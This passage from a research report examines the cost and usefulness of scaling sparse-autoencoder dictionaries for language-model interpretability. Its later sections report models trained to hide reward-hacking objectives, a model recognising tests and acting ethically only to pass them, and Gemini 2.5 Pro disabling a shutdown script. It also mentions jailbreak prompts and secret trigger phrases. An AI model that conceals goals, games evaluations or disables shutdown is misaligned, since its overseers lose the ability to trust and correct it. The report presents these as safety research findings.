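| Activations twice as long | × 2 |
| Text grows in proportion to n | × 4 |
| A billion alive latents, with 65% of the total dead | × 6 |
| No saving from sparse kernels | × 6 |
| Training continues to convergence | × 9 |
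| 100 layers | × 100 |
| A trillion latents | × 89,000 |

OpenAI stopped its largest run early, so scaling up from 40 billion tokens understates the text needed. The convergence row therefore starts from the estimate in *The Geometric Wall* that Google's million-latent dictionaries needed about 60 billion tokens. If the tokens needed grow as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, a billion latents would need about 5 trillion tokens.

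The number of latents affects the compute far more than anything else. The first five changes together would multiply the compute by about 10,000, because some of them reinforce each other, but going from a billion latents to a trillion would increase it much more. OpenAI's phrase "billions or trillions" therefore covers a range from a project that a company could pay for to one that nobody could.

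### Memory and storage

A dictionary's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that train it. Adam, the usual training algorithm, also keeps two running averages for each weight. At 32 bits per number, the weights and averages of OpenAI's 16.8-million-latent dictionary take about 5 terabytes (TB). Gao and colleagues split it into 512 parts of about 10 gigabytes (GB) each. A billion latents would take about 295 TB, which would fill about 3,700 chips with 80 GB each. The largest AI companies have many more chips than that, but a trillion latents would need 3.7 million.

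OpenAI processed 131,072 tokens at a time in most of its experiments. Storing a 16-bit score for each of a billion latents on that many tokens would take another 262 TB, so researchers would have to compute the scores in smaller pieces.

Activations also take far more space than text. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) note in *Llama Scope* that a token takes 2 bytes as text and about 8,000 bytes as an activation of Llama 3.1 8B. Google saved about 20 pebibytes of activations for Gemma Scope. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again, which matters when several dictionaries use the same data.

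He and colleagues instead generated activations as they were needed. This let them train a dictionary on a single A100 GPU, but they had to repeat the work for each new width. Saving the activations would have taken about 2 TB of storage and a disk that could read at least 500 megabytes per second.

Running GPT-4 on 570 billion tokens would produce about 14 petabytes (PB) of activations per layer at 16 bits per number, or 1,400 PB for 100 layers. Google's largest project so far, Gemma Scope 2, stored about 110 PB, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

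Generating the activations would be comparatively cheap. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, collected 3 billion activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. The company modified software designed to serve models to many users and reached 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs. Ten machines finished in about six hours and produced about 33 TB of compressed data. At the same speed, 570 billion tokens would take about 91,000 GPU-hours, which would cost less than $200,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

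### What developers have trained so far

Anthropic's dictionary of 34 million latents, from May 2024, appears to be the widest that any developer has disclosed as of December 2026. But OpenAI's dictionary had more alive latents, about 15.6 million compared with Anthropic's 12 million.

Dead latents waste compute because the encoder still scores them. With 65% dead, each alive latent takes 2.7 times as much compute as it would with 7% dead. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no precautions. Their main remedies were the loss term that revives dead latents, which raised the compute by about 10%, and starting each latent's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder weights.

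Since 2024, the largest public projects have covered more layers and more models instead of making dictionaries wider.

| Subject model | Widest dictionary | Layers covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | 34 million latents | 1 |
| GPT-4 (2024) | 16.8 million | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B (2024) | 1 million | All, but only 3 per model at full width |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 131,000 | All 32 |
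| Gemma 3, five sizes (2025) | 1 million | All, but only 4 per model at full width |

Full coverage takes a lot of compute even at these widths. Gemma Scope has more than 30 million latents in total, about as many as Anthropic's single dictionary, and many of them probably overlap. According to Google DeepMind (2024), the project took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. Gemma Scope 2 covers models with up to 27 billion parameters, and its dictionaries have more than a trillion parameters in total. A billion-latent dictionary for one layer of GPT-4 would have about 25 times as many parameters as all of those dictionaries combined.

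Developers have also trained dictionaries on much larger open models, but have said less about the dictionaries' sizes. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presents two for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. It doesn't give their widths, but one example from the general dictionary is latent number 24,186, so that dictionary has at least that many latents. Goodfire has not given a width for Kimi K2 Thinking either. If we scale down from OpenAI's run, 3 billion activations would suit a dictionary of about 300,000 latents under the n^0.65 rule, or 1.3 million if the amount of text grows in proportion to width. Developers can therefore train dictionaries on models with a trillion parameters, but those dictionaries probably still have far fewer than a billion latents.

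Some newer dictionaries, called cross-layer transcoders, cover the whole model at once. An ordinary transcoder predicts the output of one of the model's processing blocks from its input, instead of rebuilding a single activation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and every later one. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that the number of parameters therefore grows with the square of the number of layers. In a 100-layer model, a latent would have one set of encoder weights and about 50 sets of decoder weights on average, making it about 26 times as large as an ordinary latent.

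Sparse kernels kept the growth in compute roughly proportional to the number of layers, but memory use remained a problem. Gemma Scope 2 includes cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters, with up to about 512,000 latents. Anthropic's 2025 cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents across all layers.

### Labelling the latents

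A trained dictionary is a list of numbered directions, one for each latent, and someone has to work out what each one means. Researchers usually show a language model some passages where a latent is active and ask it for a description. Juang, Paulo and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that labelling 1.5 million latents this way would cost about $1,300 with an open Llama model or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the same price per latent, labelling a billion would cost $0.9 million to $5.7 million, and labelling a trillion would cost $0.9 billion to $5.7 billion. Labelling would therefore be a small part of the total cost.

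Finding example passages for the labelling model also takes little compute. If the rarest latents are active once in a billion tokens, collecting 20 examples of each requires searching about 20 billion tokens, a small fraction of the training text.

Checking the labels is harder. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that predicted activity on every "stop" still scored high, because the scoring method mostly checked whether the explanation covered the cases where the latent was active and did much less to penalise false alarms. They found that testing for false alarms with GPT-4 was extremely expensive, and that the problem gets worse as latents become rarer and more specific. A billion cheap labels could therefore include many that are too broad.

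People could also check only a tiny sample. Reading a billion labels at ten seconds each would take more than 300 years.

### Scoring fewer latents with experts

The encoder's scoring step takes most of the compute once sparse kernels have sped up the rest. Mudide and colleagues reduce it with a Switch dictionary, based on the mixture-of-experts design used in many large language models. They divide the latents among N smaller dictionaries, called experts. A small network called a router sends each activation to one expert, so the encoder scores only 1/N of the latents. An additional loss term penalizes uneven use of the experts.

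Tests of Switch dictionaries on GPT-2 small used about 820 million tokens and 32 active latents. Dictionaries with 8 or 64 experts often matched the error of ordinary TopK dictionaries while using about a tenth of the compute. Other tests kept the total number of latents fixed and used up to 128 experts, which cut the computation per activation by up to a factor of 128. The error was somewhat higher than TopK's but mostly lower than that of the older ReLU design.

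The weakness of Switch dictionaries is that several experts may need their own latent for the same concept, because some concepts appear together with many different others. In Switch dictionaries, 5–10% of latents had a near-duplicate (another latent with a cosine similarity above 0.9), compared with none in ordinary TopK dictionaries. A Switch dictionary therefore needs more latents to reach the same error, although the difference shrank as the dictionaries grew. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) proposes a multi-expert design meant to make the experts more specialised.

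Mudide and colleagues expect their method to save more compute on larger models, but their main results come from a model with 768-dimensional activations. The method also worked well on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, and less well on the outputs of individual blocks within layers. It doesn't reduce the number of parameters, so a billion latents would still fill the memory of thousands of chips. But using the finished dictionary would take much less compute, since the encoder would score only one expert's latents on each token.

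### Using fewer bits

Storing numbers less precisely saves memory and time. Goodfire's *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* compared eleven combinations of precision on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B. With 16-bit weights and 8-bit running averages, a dictionary of 262,144 latents used 45% as much memory as the 32-bit version and trained 1.4 times as fast.

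A second technique recomputes the largest intermediate results in pieces instead of storing them. It roughly halves the memory again but makes each step 1.3 to 1.4 times slower. With both techniques, a dictionary of 1,048,576 latents fitted on one H100 alongside Gemma 2 2B. The run lasted only 200 steps, which is enough to show that training at this width is possible on one chip but not to judge the quality of the latents. At that run's speed, training on 16 billion tokens, as Google did for its million-latent dictionaries, would take about 35 days.

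The lower precision caused one serious problem, a large error on the first token of a text. This token has an unusually large activation, about 14 times the normal size in Gemma, and was not in the training data. The dictionary with 8-bit averages had 23 times the error of the full-precision one on these tokens. The two dictionaries did not differ significantly on a standard set of 113 classification tasks.

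Stochastic rounding avoided most of the damage. Ordinary rounding can erase a small update every time, whereas stochastic rounding goes up or down at random, so small updates are preserved on average. With stochastic rounding, the error fell to about twice that of full precision, and training took only 1.6% longer.

Low precision has trouble with large activations because of their size, not because they were missing from the training data. Tokens with unusually small activations were missing too, and all eleven versions handled them about equally well, so the result doesn't show that low precision loses rare concepts. Large activations also became harder to reconstruct in wider dictionaries, even at full precision. When the width rose from 32,768 to 131,072, the error on them went from about 3 times the error on ordinary tokens to 17 times. A billion-latent dictionary could have a low average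 error and still do badly on such inputs.

### Sharing work across layers

Training 100 separate dictionaries probably repeats a lot of work, because a model carries much of the same information from one layer to the next. McDougall and colleagues saw this when they built multi-layer dictionaries by combining latents from single-layer ones. Many latents from different layers represented roughly the same concept, so the researchers changed their method to skip later latents that closely matched earlier ones. Starting from trained latents also saved them from training multi-layer dictionaries from scratch, which takes more compute than training single-layer ones.

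A simpler option is to train one dictionary for each group of layers, as *Group-SAE* (2024) proposes. A model with 100 layers in groups of five would need 20 dictionaries instead of 100. This would reduce training compute by a factor of five at most, and by less if the shared dictionaries had to be wider or needed more text to capture differences between layers.

### The savings compared with the gap

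Going from OpenAI's 2024 run to a billion latents at each of 100 layers raises the compute by a factor of about 85,000. The lower estimate of 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations already includes the full saving from sparse kernels. If Switch dictionaries saved a further factor of 10, low precision a factor of 1.4, and grouping layers a factor of 5, the compute would fall by a factor of 70, to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about as much as GPT-4's training used, and around 1% of what the largest training runs of 2026 probably use.

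This calculation is optimistic because researchers have measured the first two savings only on small models, and the third is a guess. The savings may also overlap, and training to convergence would multiply the compute by about nine. Even so, a billion latents per layer no longer looks clearly infeasible for a model of GPT-4's size. With the same savings, a trillion per layer would take about 1.8 × 10³⁰ operations, or roughly as many as 900 of the largest 2026 runs.

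Covering one subject at a time would be much cheaper. Suppose a field makes up 0.1% of ordinary text, and one of its concepts appears once in a billion tokens overall. In text from that field alone, the concept appears about once in a million tokens. A dictionary trained on that text could find the concept with about a million latents if what matters is the concept's frequency in the dictionary's own training text, which is still an open question. For one layer of GPT-4, training the dictionary would take about 6 billion tokens and $200 to $1,000 of compute. Generating the activations would probably cost more than the training.

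Developers already build dictionaries for single fields. One of Goodfire's two dictionaries for DeepSeek R1 was trained only on mathematical reasoning. A thousand dictionaries with a million latents each, all for different fields, would have a billion latents in total and take about 1/89 of the compute of a single billion-latent dictionary. But they would contain many copies of common concepts and miss rare concepts in any field that developers left out.

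## Tests of what incomplete dictionaries can do

A billion-latent dictionary for one layer of GPT-4 would cost tens of millions of dollars, so developers need to know what the extra latents would improve. Existing dictionaries are usually worse than simpler methods at detecting concepts researchers already know about, but they have done better at suggesting concepts nobody had thought to look for. Adding latents improves some test results, worsens others and leaves several unchanged.

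### Detecting harmful requests

The standard tool for telling from a chatbot's activations whether a user is asking for help with something harmful is a linear probe, a classifier that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each entry of the activation. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether dictionaries could do better on unfamiliar prompts. They expected so because a linear probe weighs thousands of entries and can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, while a classifier limited to a few latents should have to rely on relevant concepts such as danger or violence.

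The subject model was the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training prompts included jailbreaks, which are text added to a prompt to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. They also included harmless tasks that looked harmful, such as counting the words in a dangerous request. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other collections, with different jailbreaks and harmless tasks.

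The team scored each classifier by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent did worse. Classifiers with five or more latents were almost perfect on familiar prompts, but their scores fell more than the probe's on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. The probe scored so close to 1 that the dictionaries could not have beaten it by a visible margin, but Smith and colleagues would have counted scoring slightly below it as a success.

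Reconstruction error explains part of the gap. Linear probes trained on a dictionary's reconstructions instead of the original activations scored only 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. A wider dictionary might recover some of that. Further training on chat conversations also helped, reducing the drop on unfamiliar prompts to 0.039 and improving the single-latent scores. This fits the evidence that a dictionary finds more concepts in text where those concepts are common.

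The dictionaries did help the team clean up its data. The researchers looked at the latents that differed most between harmful and harmless prompts and noticed differences in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets. They removed these differences before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

### A comparison on 113 tasks

Dictionaries might happen to do badly on any single task, so *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 113 yes-or-no tasks. These included whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a headline ran on the front page and whether a sentence is grammatical. The main model studied was Gemma 2 9B.

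The design imitates a researcher who tries several methods on each task, keeps the one that does best on validation data and tests it on fresh data. Kantamneni and colleagues first gave this researcher five ordinary methods, including logistic regression (a linear probe) and small neural networks. They then added classifiers built on 16 or 128 latents, from dictionaries with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. If dictionaries offered anything extra, the larger set of methods should have scored higher.

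With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would have picked a dictionary on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score would have fallen slightly. Dictionaries gave no average gain with as few as two training examples, or when one class made up 5% of the data. They also did worse on average than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test prompts differed from the training prompts.

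In one failure, a latent for the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French. It did not activate on the French phrase at all, so it was closer to a latent for the two English words than to a latent for a kind of room.

These results conflict with a 2024 study by Anthropic, which found a slight advantage for dictionaries in detecting questions about biological weapons. Anthropic combined each latent's activity over the whole prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. When they switched to the whole prompt on a random sample of their tasks, the dictionaries' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the competing probes used the whole prompt too. Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from an uneven comparison, although Anthropic's task may be one of the few where dictionaries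 win.

In a dictionary with a million latents, Kantamneni and colleagues also found one that activated on ungrammatical sentences and often did not match the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. A vote by three language models on 1,000 of the sentences contradicted 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. However, the researchers could also have found the bad labels with logistic regression, because most of the sentences that it classified as ungrammatical, despite their being labelled grammatical, really were ungrammatical.

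### Whether classification is the right test

Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect dictionary might not beat a linear probe on such tasks. Marks thought the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts, which is more a claim about classifiers than about dictionaries. A probe is trained on labelled examples of the concept, whereas a dictionary has to find it without labels.

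Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the DeepMind study, replied that a clear gap still suggests the dictionaries failed to find the right concepts. He also pointed to failures on other tasks, including attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and argued that if dictionaries were a major advance, good uses should not be so hard to find. DeepMind gave dictionaries a lower priority partly because of these failures.

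Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, attribute the mixed results to whether the researcher already knows which concept to look for. Dictionaries lose on tasks where the researcher names a concept, then tries to detect it or make the model express it. Many methods can do that, and prompting is often enough for the second task. Dictionaries do better when the researcher is trying to find an unknown concept, as when a publisher wants to know what makes people click on headlines.

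For the headline problem, researchers trained a dictionary on numerical summaries of the texts, picked the latents that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. The resulting hypotheses were statistically significant more often than those from topic models or from asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful. A similar method applied to data on which chatbot answers people prefer revealed a tendency to favour toxic responses.

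Anthropic used related dictionaries to study how a model writes rhyming couplets. A latent for "rabbit" was active after a first line ending in "grab it", before the model had written any of the second line. This suggested that the model had planned its rhyme, and Anthropic confirmed this by intervening on the model.

An incomplete dictionary suits this kind of work because researchers can check each discovery without it. Once they suspect that a concept matters, they can label the texts for it directly, so it does no harm if the latent misses many cases. Failing to find a concept is much weaker evidence than finding one, because even Anthropic's largest dictionary probably lacks latents for most of Claude 3 Sonnet's concepts. A search that found no sign of deception could easily have missed a rare form of it.

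Discovery is also a reason to want more latents, because wider dictionaries have more specific ones. Peng and colleagues note that if the "rabbit" latent had responded to all animals, it could not have shown whether the model was planning that particular rhyme.

### Hidden objectives and model reports

Anthropic's 2025 auditing game tested whether teams could discover a safety problem in a model. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Other teams then looked for the problem using conversations with the model, interpretability tools and the training data. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), several teams found the hidden objective, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data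 failed.

This makes it hard to say how much the dictionaries contributed. Marks, who worked on the game, later said that searching the training data by meaning had proved a good alternative to the dictionary-based method. Marks took this mainly as a sign that training data is easier to understand without interpretability tools than the researchers had realised. Dictionaries may be more useful to an auditor who has only the model and can't search its training data.

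Anthropic has since used interpretability tools for its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The research roundup *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights September 25* (2025) says the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 introduced audits of the model's internal workings. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists dictionary latents among the "practical tools" Anthropic tried out for investigating the model's behaviour.

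In April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its most capable frontier model to date. According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic trained a dictionary on one layer of the model, about two-thirds of the way through. To find the latents that mattered for a given behaviour, it estimated how much a small change in each latent would alter the output. The latents' labels included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

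So Anthropic finds single-layer dictionaries useful enough to consult when it assesses its most capable models. This is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, because it doesn't show what the investigators would have missed without the dictionary.

### OpenAI's tests at different widths

None of these uses shows that a wider dictionary would have done better. Gao and colleagues tested the effect of width in three ways, mostly on GPT-2 small, and wider dictionaries generally scored higher on all three.

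For each of 61 classification tasks, Gao and colleagues looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer. They used each latent's score before the TopK cutoff, which is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, like the output of a linear probe. A wider dictionary therefore offers more probes to choose from, and some of its advantage could come from that alone. Gao and colleagues also call the measure quite noisy.

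They also ran this test on GPT-4 dictionaries with about 128,000, 1 million and 16.8 million latents. The best latents predicted the answers better than the best single entries of the activation, but this is an easy standard to beat, since single entries rarely track one property. In the widest dictionary, latents that matched the tasks began to appear only after about 10 billion tokens, a quarter of the way through training.

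The explanation test measured how often automatically written token-pattern rules raised false alarms or missed real activations. The rules fitted best for wide dictionaries with few active latents. We should partly expect this from feature splitting, because a latent that responds to a single phrase is easier to capture in a rule than one that responds to a broad idea.

The third test switched off one latent at a time and measured how widely the effects spread over the model's predictions for the next few tokens. If the model's computations are sparse, a real concept should affect only a few predictions. Switching off a latent affected the equivalent of 10–14% of the possible predictions, compared with 60% for switching off a single entry of the activation.

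### Better explanations, worse separation

Later tests found that widening a dictionary can also hurt its performance. In *SAEBench* (2025), Karvonen, Rager and colleagues compared more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs on eight measures. Their own dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and they also tested Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries with up to a million.

Wider dictionaries recovered more of the subject model's loss, and a language model could explain their latents more accurately. *CE-Bench* (2025) reports a similar rise in its own interpretability score as dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents. But feature absorption got worse with width, and most designs became worse at separating one concept from another.

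One of the separation tests starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so it confuses profession with gender. The researchers then remove the 20 latents most closely tied to gender and measure how much better the classifier identifies professions in a balanced set of biographies. This resembles removing an unwanted concept when no labelled data isolates it, a use that Marks considers more valuable than discovery.

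Karvonen and colleagues suspect that splitting causes the decline. If a wide dictionary spreads gender over 100 latents, removing 20 of them leaves most of the concept in place. But most designs still got worse with width when the researchers varied the number of removed latents from 5 to 500, so the limit of 20 can't be the whole explanation. Absorption may contribute, since latents for particular names or jobs could contain some of the gender information.

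Training length is another possible cause. Karvonen and colleagues trained every dictionary on 500 million tokens, whatever its width. The 16,000-latent dictionaries they checked during training had reached most of their final scores by 50 million tokens, but wider ones may need much longer. The million-latent Gemma Scope dictionaries were probably undertrained too.

### Tests that barely change with width

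Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary width mattered little on their 113 tasks. Among dictionaries with 16,000 to 1 million latents, the narrowest did best on average, but only by a tiny margin. Having more latents active on each token helped much more.

In 2026, Goodfire used the same set of tasks to compare twelve dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, all trained with low-precision arithmetic. There was one dictionary for each combination of three widths and four amounts of training text, from 114 million to 909 million tokens. The next table gives the average AUROC of classifiers that used only a few latents, and the error on the first token of a text as a multiple of the error on ordinary tokens.

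| Latents | Range of AUROC | Average AUROC | Relative error on first tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32,768 | 0.784–0.786 | 0.785 | 8–147 |
| 131,072 | 0.778–0.792 | 0.786 | 20–568 |
| 524,288 | 0.775–0.781 | 0.778 | 270–5,508 |

A probe on the raw activations scored 0.926, about 0.14 higher than each of the twelve dictionaries. Sixteen times as many latents or eight times as much text made no visible difference. Part of the gap arises because the probe could use every entry of the activation, while the other classifiers could use only a few latents. The error on first tokens rose with width, as it had in Goodfire's full-precision runs.

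The test can't detect small changes. Two training runs with identical settings differed by 0.008, mostly because of randomness in fitting the classifiers, and Goodfire puts the smallest detectable difference between dictionaries at 0.028. The twelve scores span only 0.017, so greater width could modestly help or hurt without the test showing it.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) also found that width made little difference. It tested how well descriptions of latents hold up when a text changes, separating the effects of script, wording, language and meaning on the latents of Gemma 3 27B. Script had the largest effect and meaning the smallest. The results were nearly identical for dictionaries of 16,000 and 262,000 latents, so a wider dictionary might well have the same trouble with "living room" in French.

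### A dictionary a hundred times wider

| Test | Widest dictionary | A hundred times wider | Effect of width so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goodfire | 524,288 latents | 52 million | None detected |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 1 million | 100 million | Almost none |
| Karvonen and colleagues | 1 million | 100 million | Better explanations, worse separation in most designs |
| Gao and colleagues | 16.8 million | 1.7 billion | Generally better, measured mostly on GPT-2 small |

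Goodfire's results give a rough upper limit on how much width could help with its tasks. If every sixteenfold increase in width added 0.028, the largest gain the test could have missed, a dictionary with 52 million latents would score 0.047 higher than the widest one tested. That would close about a third of the gap to the raw-activation probe, and a billion latents would close about half. The true gain is probably smaller, since the widest dictionaries scored slightly lower than the others. However, all of Goodfire's training runs were short, and a trend measured over a factor of 16 may not continue over a factor of 2,000.

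This limit applies only to the kinds of concepts in the tests, which are mostly common ones such as sentiment, professions and programming languages. Under Anthropic's frequency rule, going from 1 million to 100 million alive latents would add concepts that appear between once in a million and once in 100 million tokens. Tests on common concepts can't show how useful those latents would be, but they do suggest that width alone won't fix dictionaries' existing weaknesses on common concepts.

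The frequency of the test concepts also helps explain why the results seem to conflict. As a dictionary gets wider, its latents become more specific, which makes them easier to describe and more useful for finding unexpected details. But broad concepts also get spread over more latents, which makes it harder to detect or remove a whole concept at once. Specific latents therefore do better on OpenAI's explanation test and worse on the gender test.

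An auditing game could measure more directly how much wider dictionaries help with rare concepts. The organisers could train models to have hidden behaviours triggered by subjects of known rarity, then give the auditors dictionaries of different widths but no training data. If the frequency rule holds in practice, auditors with wider dictionaries should find behaviours with rarer triggers.

Better designs may also change how width affects the results. Matryoshka dictionaries, which keep general concepts in their early latents, were the only design in *SAEBench* that generally improved at separating concepts as they got wider, and their absorption worsened only slightly. The widest one had about 65,000 latents, so these tests don't show whether the improvement would continue at a million or a billion latents.

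## How researchers and laboratories have changed their plans

An incomplete dictionary can be useful, so the case for a complete one depends on what people want it for. The most ambitious proposed use is enumerative safety, in which researchers would list everything a model represents and use the list to show that the model will never behave dangerously. Since 2024, researchers have responded to the difficulty of this goal in several ways, and the scaling estimates explain only some of their decisions.

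### A complete list as a safety guarantee

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes enumerative safety as an "ambitious dream" in which a complete list of features would let people explain a model's computations and guarantee that it won't, for example, deceive them. Anthropic researchers proposed the idea in 2022.

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) explained the appeal of finding a complete set of a model's features. Developers would like to claim that a model will never lie or manipulate people, whatever the input. Ordinary tests can't support that claim because they measure average behaviour on inputs like those in the test set, not the worst case on unfamiliar inputs. A complete set of features would give researchers a finite list to check instead of an endless range of inputs. Olah called this idea vague and highly speculative,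 with a significant chance of failing, but also a "north star" for Anthropic's research at the time.

Even a complete list of latents would not show whether a model behaves deceptively. A model that understands novels has to represent deception, so a latent for deception does not prove bad behaviour. Anthropic researchers recognised this in 2022 and suggested a subtler claim, that no concept related to deception takes part in certain computations. Showing this would also require knowing how the model uses each concept.

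A missing latent weakens a guarantee far more than it hinders a search for problems, because a search needs only one latent that reveals the problem, while a guarantee needs a latent for every concept that could be dangerous. The next table assumes that each relevant concept is equally likely to have a latent, independently of the others.

| Chance for each concept | At least one of 10 has a latent | All 10 do | All 1,000 do |
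| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 89% | 1 in 10 million | Practically zero |
| 90% | Nearly 100% | 35% | Practically zero |
| 99% | Nearly 100% | 90% | 0.004% |
| 99.99% | Nearly 100% | 99.9% | 90% |

A dictionary that misses four-fifths of the relevant concepts would probably still expose a problem that involves ten of them. Ruling out a thousand dangerous concepts with 90% confidence would require a dictionary that misses at most one concept in 10,000.

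Extra width can't fully close this gap, because a dictionary learns only from its training text. A model's worst behaviour might depend on something that never appears there, such as a trigger phrase an attacker has kept secret. The dictionary would then have no latent for it, however wide it was. The part of each activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct could also affect the model's behaviour without appearing on the list.

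*the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions whether a complete list of a model's features exists. It accepts weaker claims about features as probably true but rejects the strong versions, which the plan to list every feature and check its safety depends on. Even a perfect dictionary would miss any part of a model's activity that doesn't consist of separate concepts.

Someone would also have to check the list of features. Olah hoped features would fall into families, so that people could understand them as they would a large but well-organised database. AI systems might do some of the checking, but people would then be trusting one AI to audit another.

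In 2025, Marks suggested that many people, perhaps most, had been excited about dictionaries because they saw them as a step towards enumerative safety. Marks had never shared that hope, but thought those people had good reason to be disappointed. In Marks's view, if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already.

### More latents for less compute

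The scaling estimates had their most direct effect at Anthropic, where researchers called for more efficient algorithms in 2024 because of the amount of compute they expected to need. They suggested splitting a dictionary into experts, as Switch dictionaries later did, and learning rare concepts from less text by using information about what affects the model's output.

OpenAI also saw the possible need for billions or trillions of features as a challenge for its scaling methods. It hoped that interpretability would one day give "strong assurances" about how powerful models behave. In the short term, it planned to test whether the features it had already found could help monitor and steer its frontier models. OpenAI added that after finding features at one point in a model, researchers must still learn how the model computes and uses them.

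In *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), Goodfire argues for scaling on the grounds that machine learning has repeatedly advanced through methods that improve with more compute and find structure in data without human labels. Sparse dictionaries are such a method, and language models can take over the tedious work of sorting and describing what the dictionaries find. Goodfire therefore expects interpretability tools to be able to keep up with frontier models. It also guesses that fewer than 150 people in the world work on interpretability full-time, which may partly explain the slow progress.

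This plan looks more feasible than it did in 2024, since training a billion latents at one layer of GPT-4 would take an estimated few percent of the compute in a large 2026 training run. It is harder to show that the extra latents would be useful. *EIS XIII*, a response to Anthropic's work of May 2024, objected that Anthropic had not yet shown that its dictionaries were more useful than simpler methods for practical engineering. That objection has held up fairly well in later tests.

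Goodfire is betting on scalable methods in general, including some that don't use dictionaries, though it says success is not guaranteed. Its optimism doesn't depend on any forecast of how many latents a frontier model needs.

### Partial understanding, judged by results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave dictionaries a lower priority in March 2025, partly because they had failed on practical tasks. Smith and colleagues also doubted that a model has one true set of concepts to find, and Nanda listed missing concepts, absorption and latents that fail to activate on many occurrences of their concept. The team discussed compute mainly as a reason to look for dictionaries of acceptable quality that need less of it. It did not argue that a complete dictionary would need too many latents.

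In late 2025 the Google DeepMind team went further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, giving up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team now chooses a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, finds a task on today's models that can measure progress, and tries the simplest methods first.

Its main example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used the difference in the model's activations between a single pair of contrasting prompts as a steering vector for awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this vector from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time.

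Dictionaries did not beat this simple method, although the DeepMind team says it would have expected them to make such steering easier. The vector might have contained concepts related to misalignment and so caused some of the behaviour it seemed to reveal. The team doubts this but thinks researchers should check for it.

In another case, the team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found, without needing to look at its activations, that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once they made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

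Evidence about scaling played some part in the change of plan. Google DeepMind says the reconstruction error of dictionaries "shows no signs of going away", and that larger dictionaries capture concepts that smaller ones had left in the error. But this is one of several obstacles the team lists. Models also spread concepts across layers, compensate when researchers switch off one of their parts, and increasingly work through long chains of reasoning and actions. The team says the strongest argument for its new approach is that it seems to have more impact.

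The team also regrets measuring its progress in 2024 by how much it lowered the error at a given sparsity. It could not say what error would be low enough, or what a somewhat lower error would allow anyone to do. The same criticism applies to the forecasts in this report, since none of the fitted curves can be converted into a chance of catching a dangerous model.

Some researchers worry that focusing on tasks will steer people away from the basic science that produces breakthroughs. The DeepMind team accepts that this might be true, and its members disagree about how much open-ended work to do. But the team argues that researchers already favour open-ended work because they enjoy it, so the next person to join the field would probably do more good on a practical problem.

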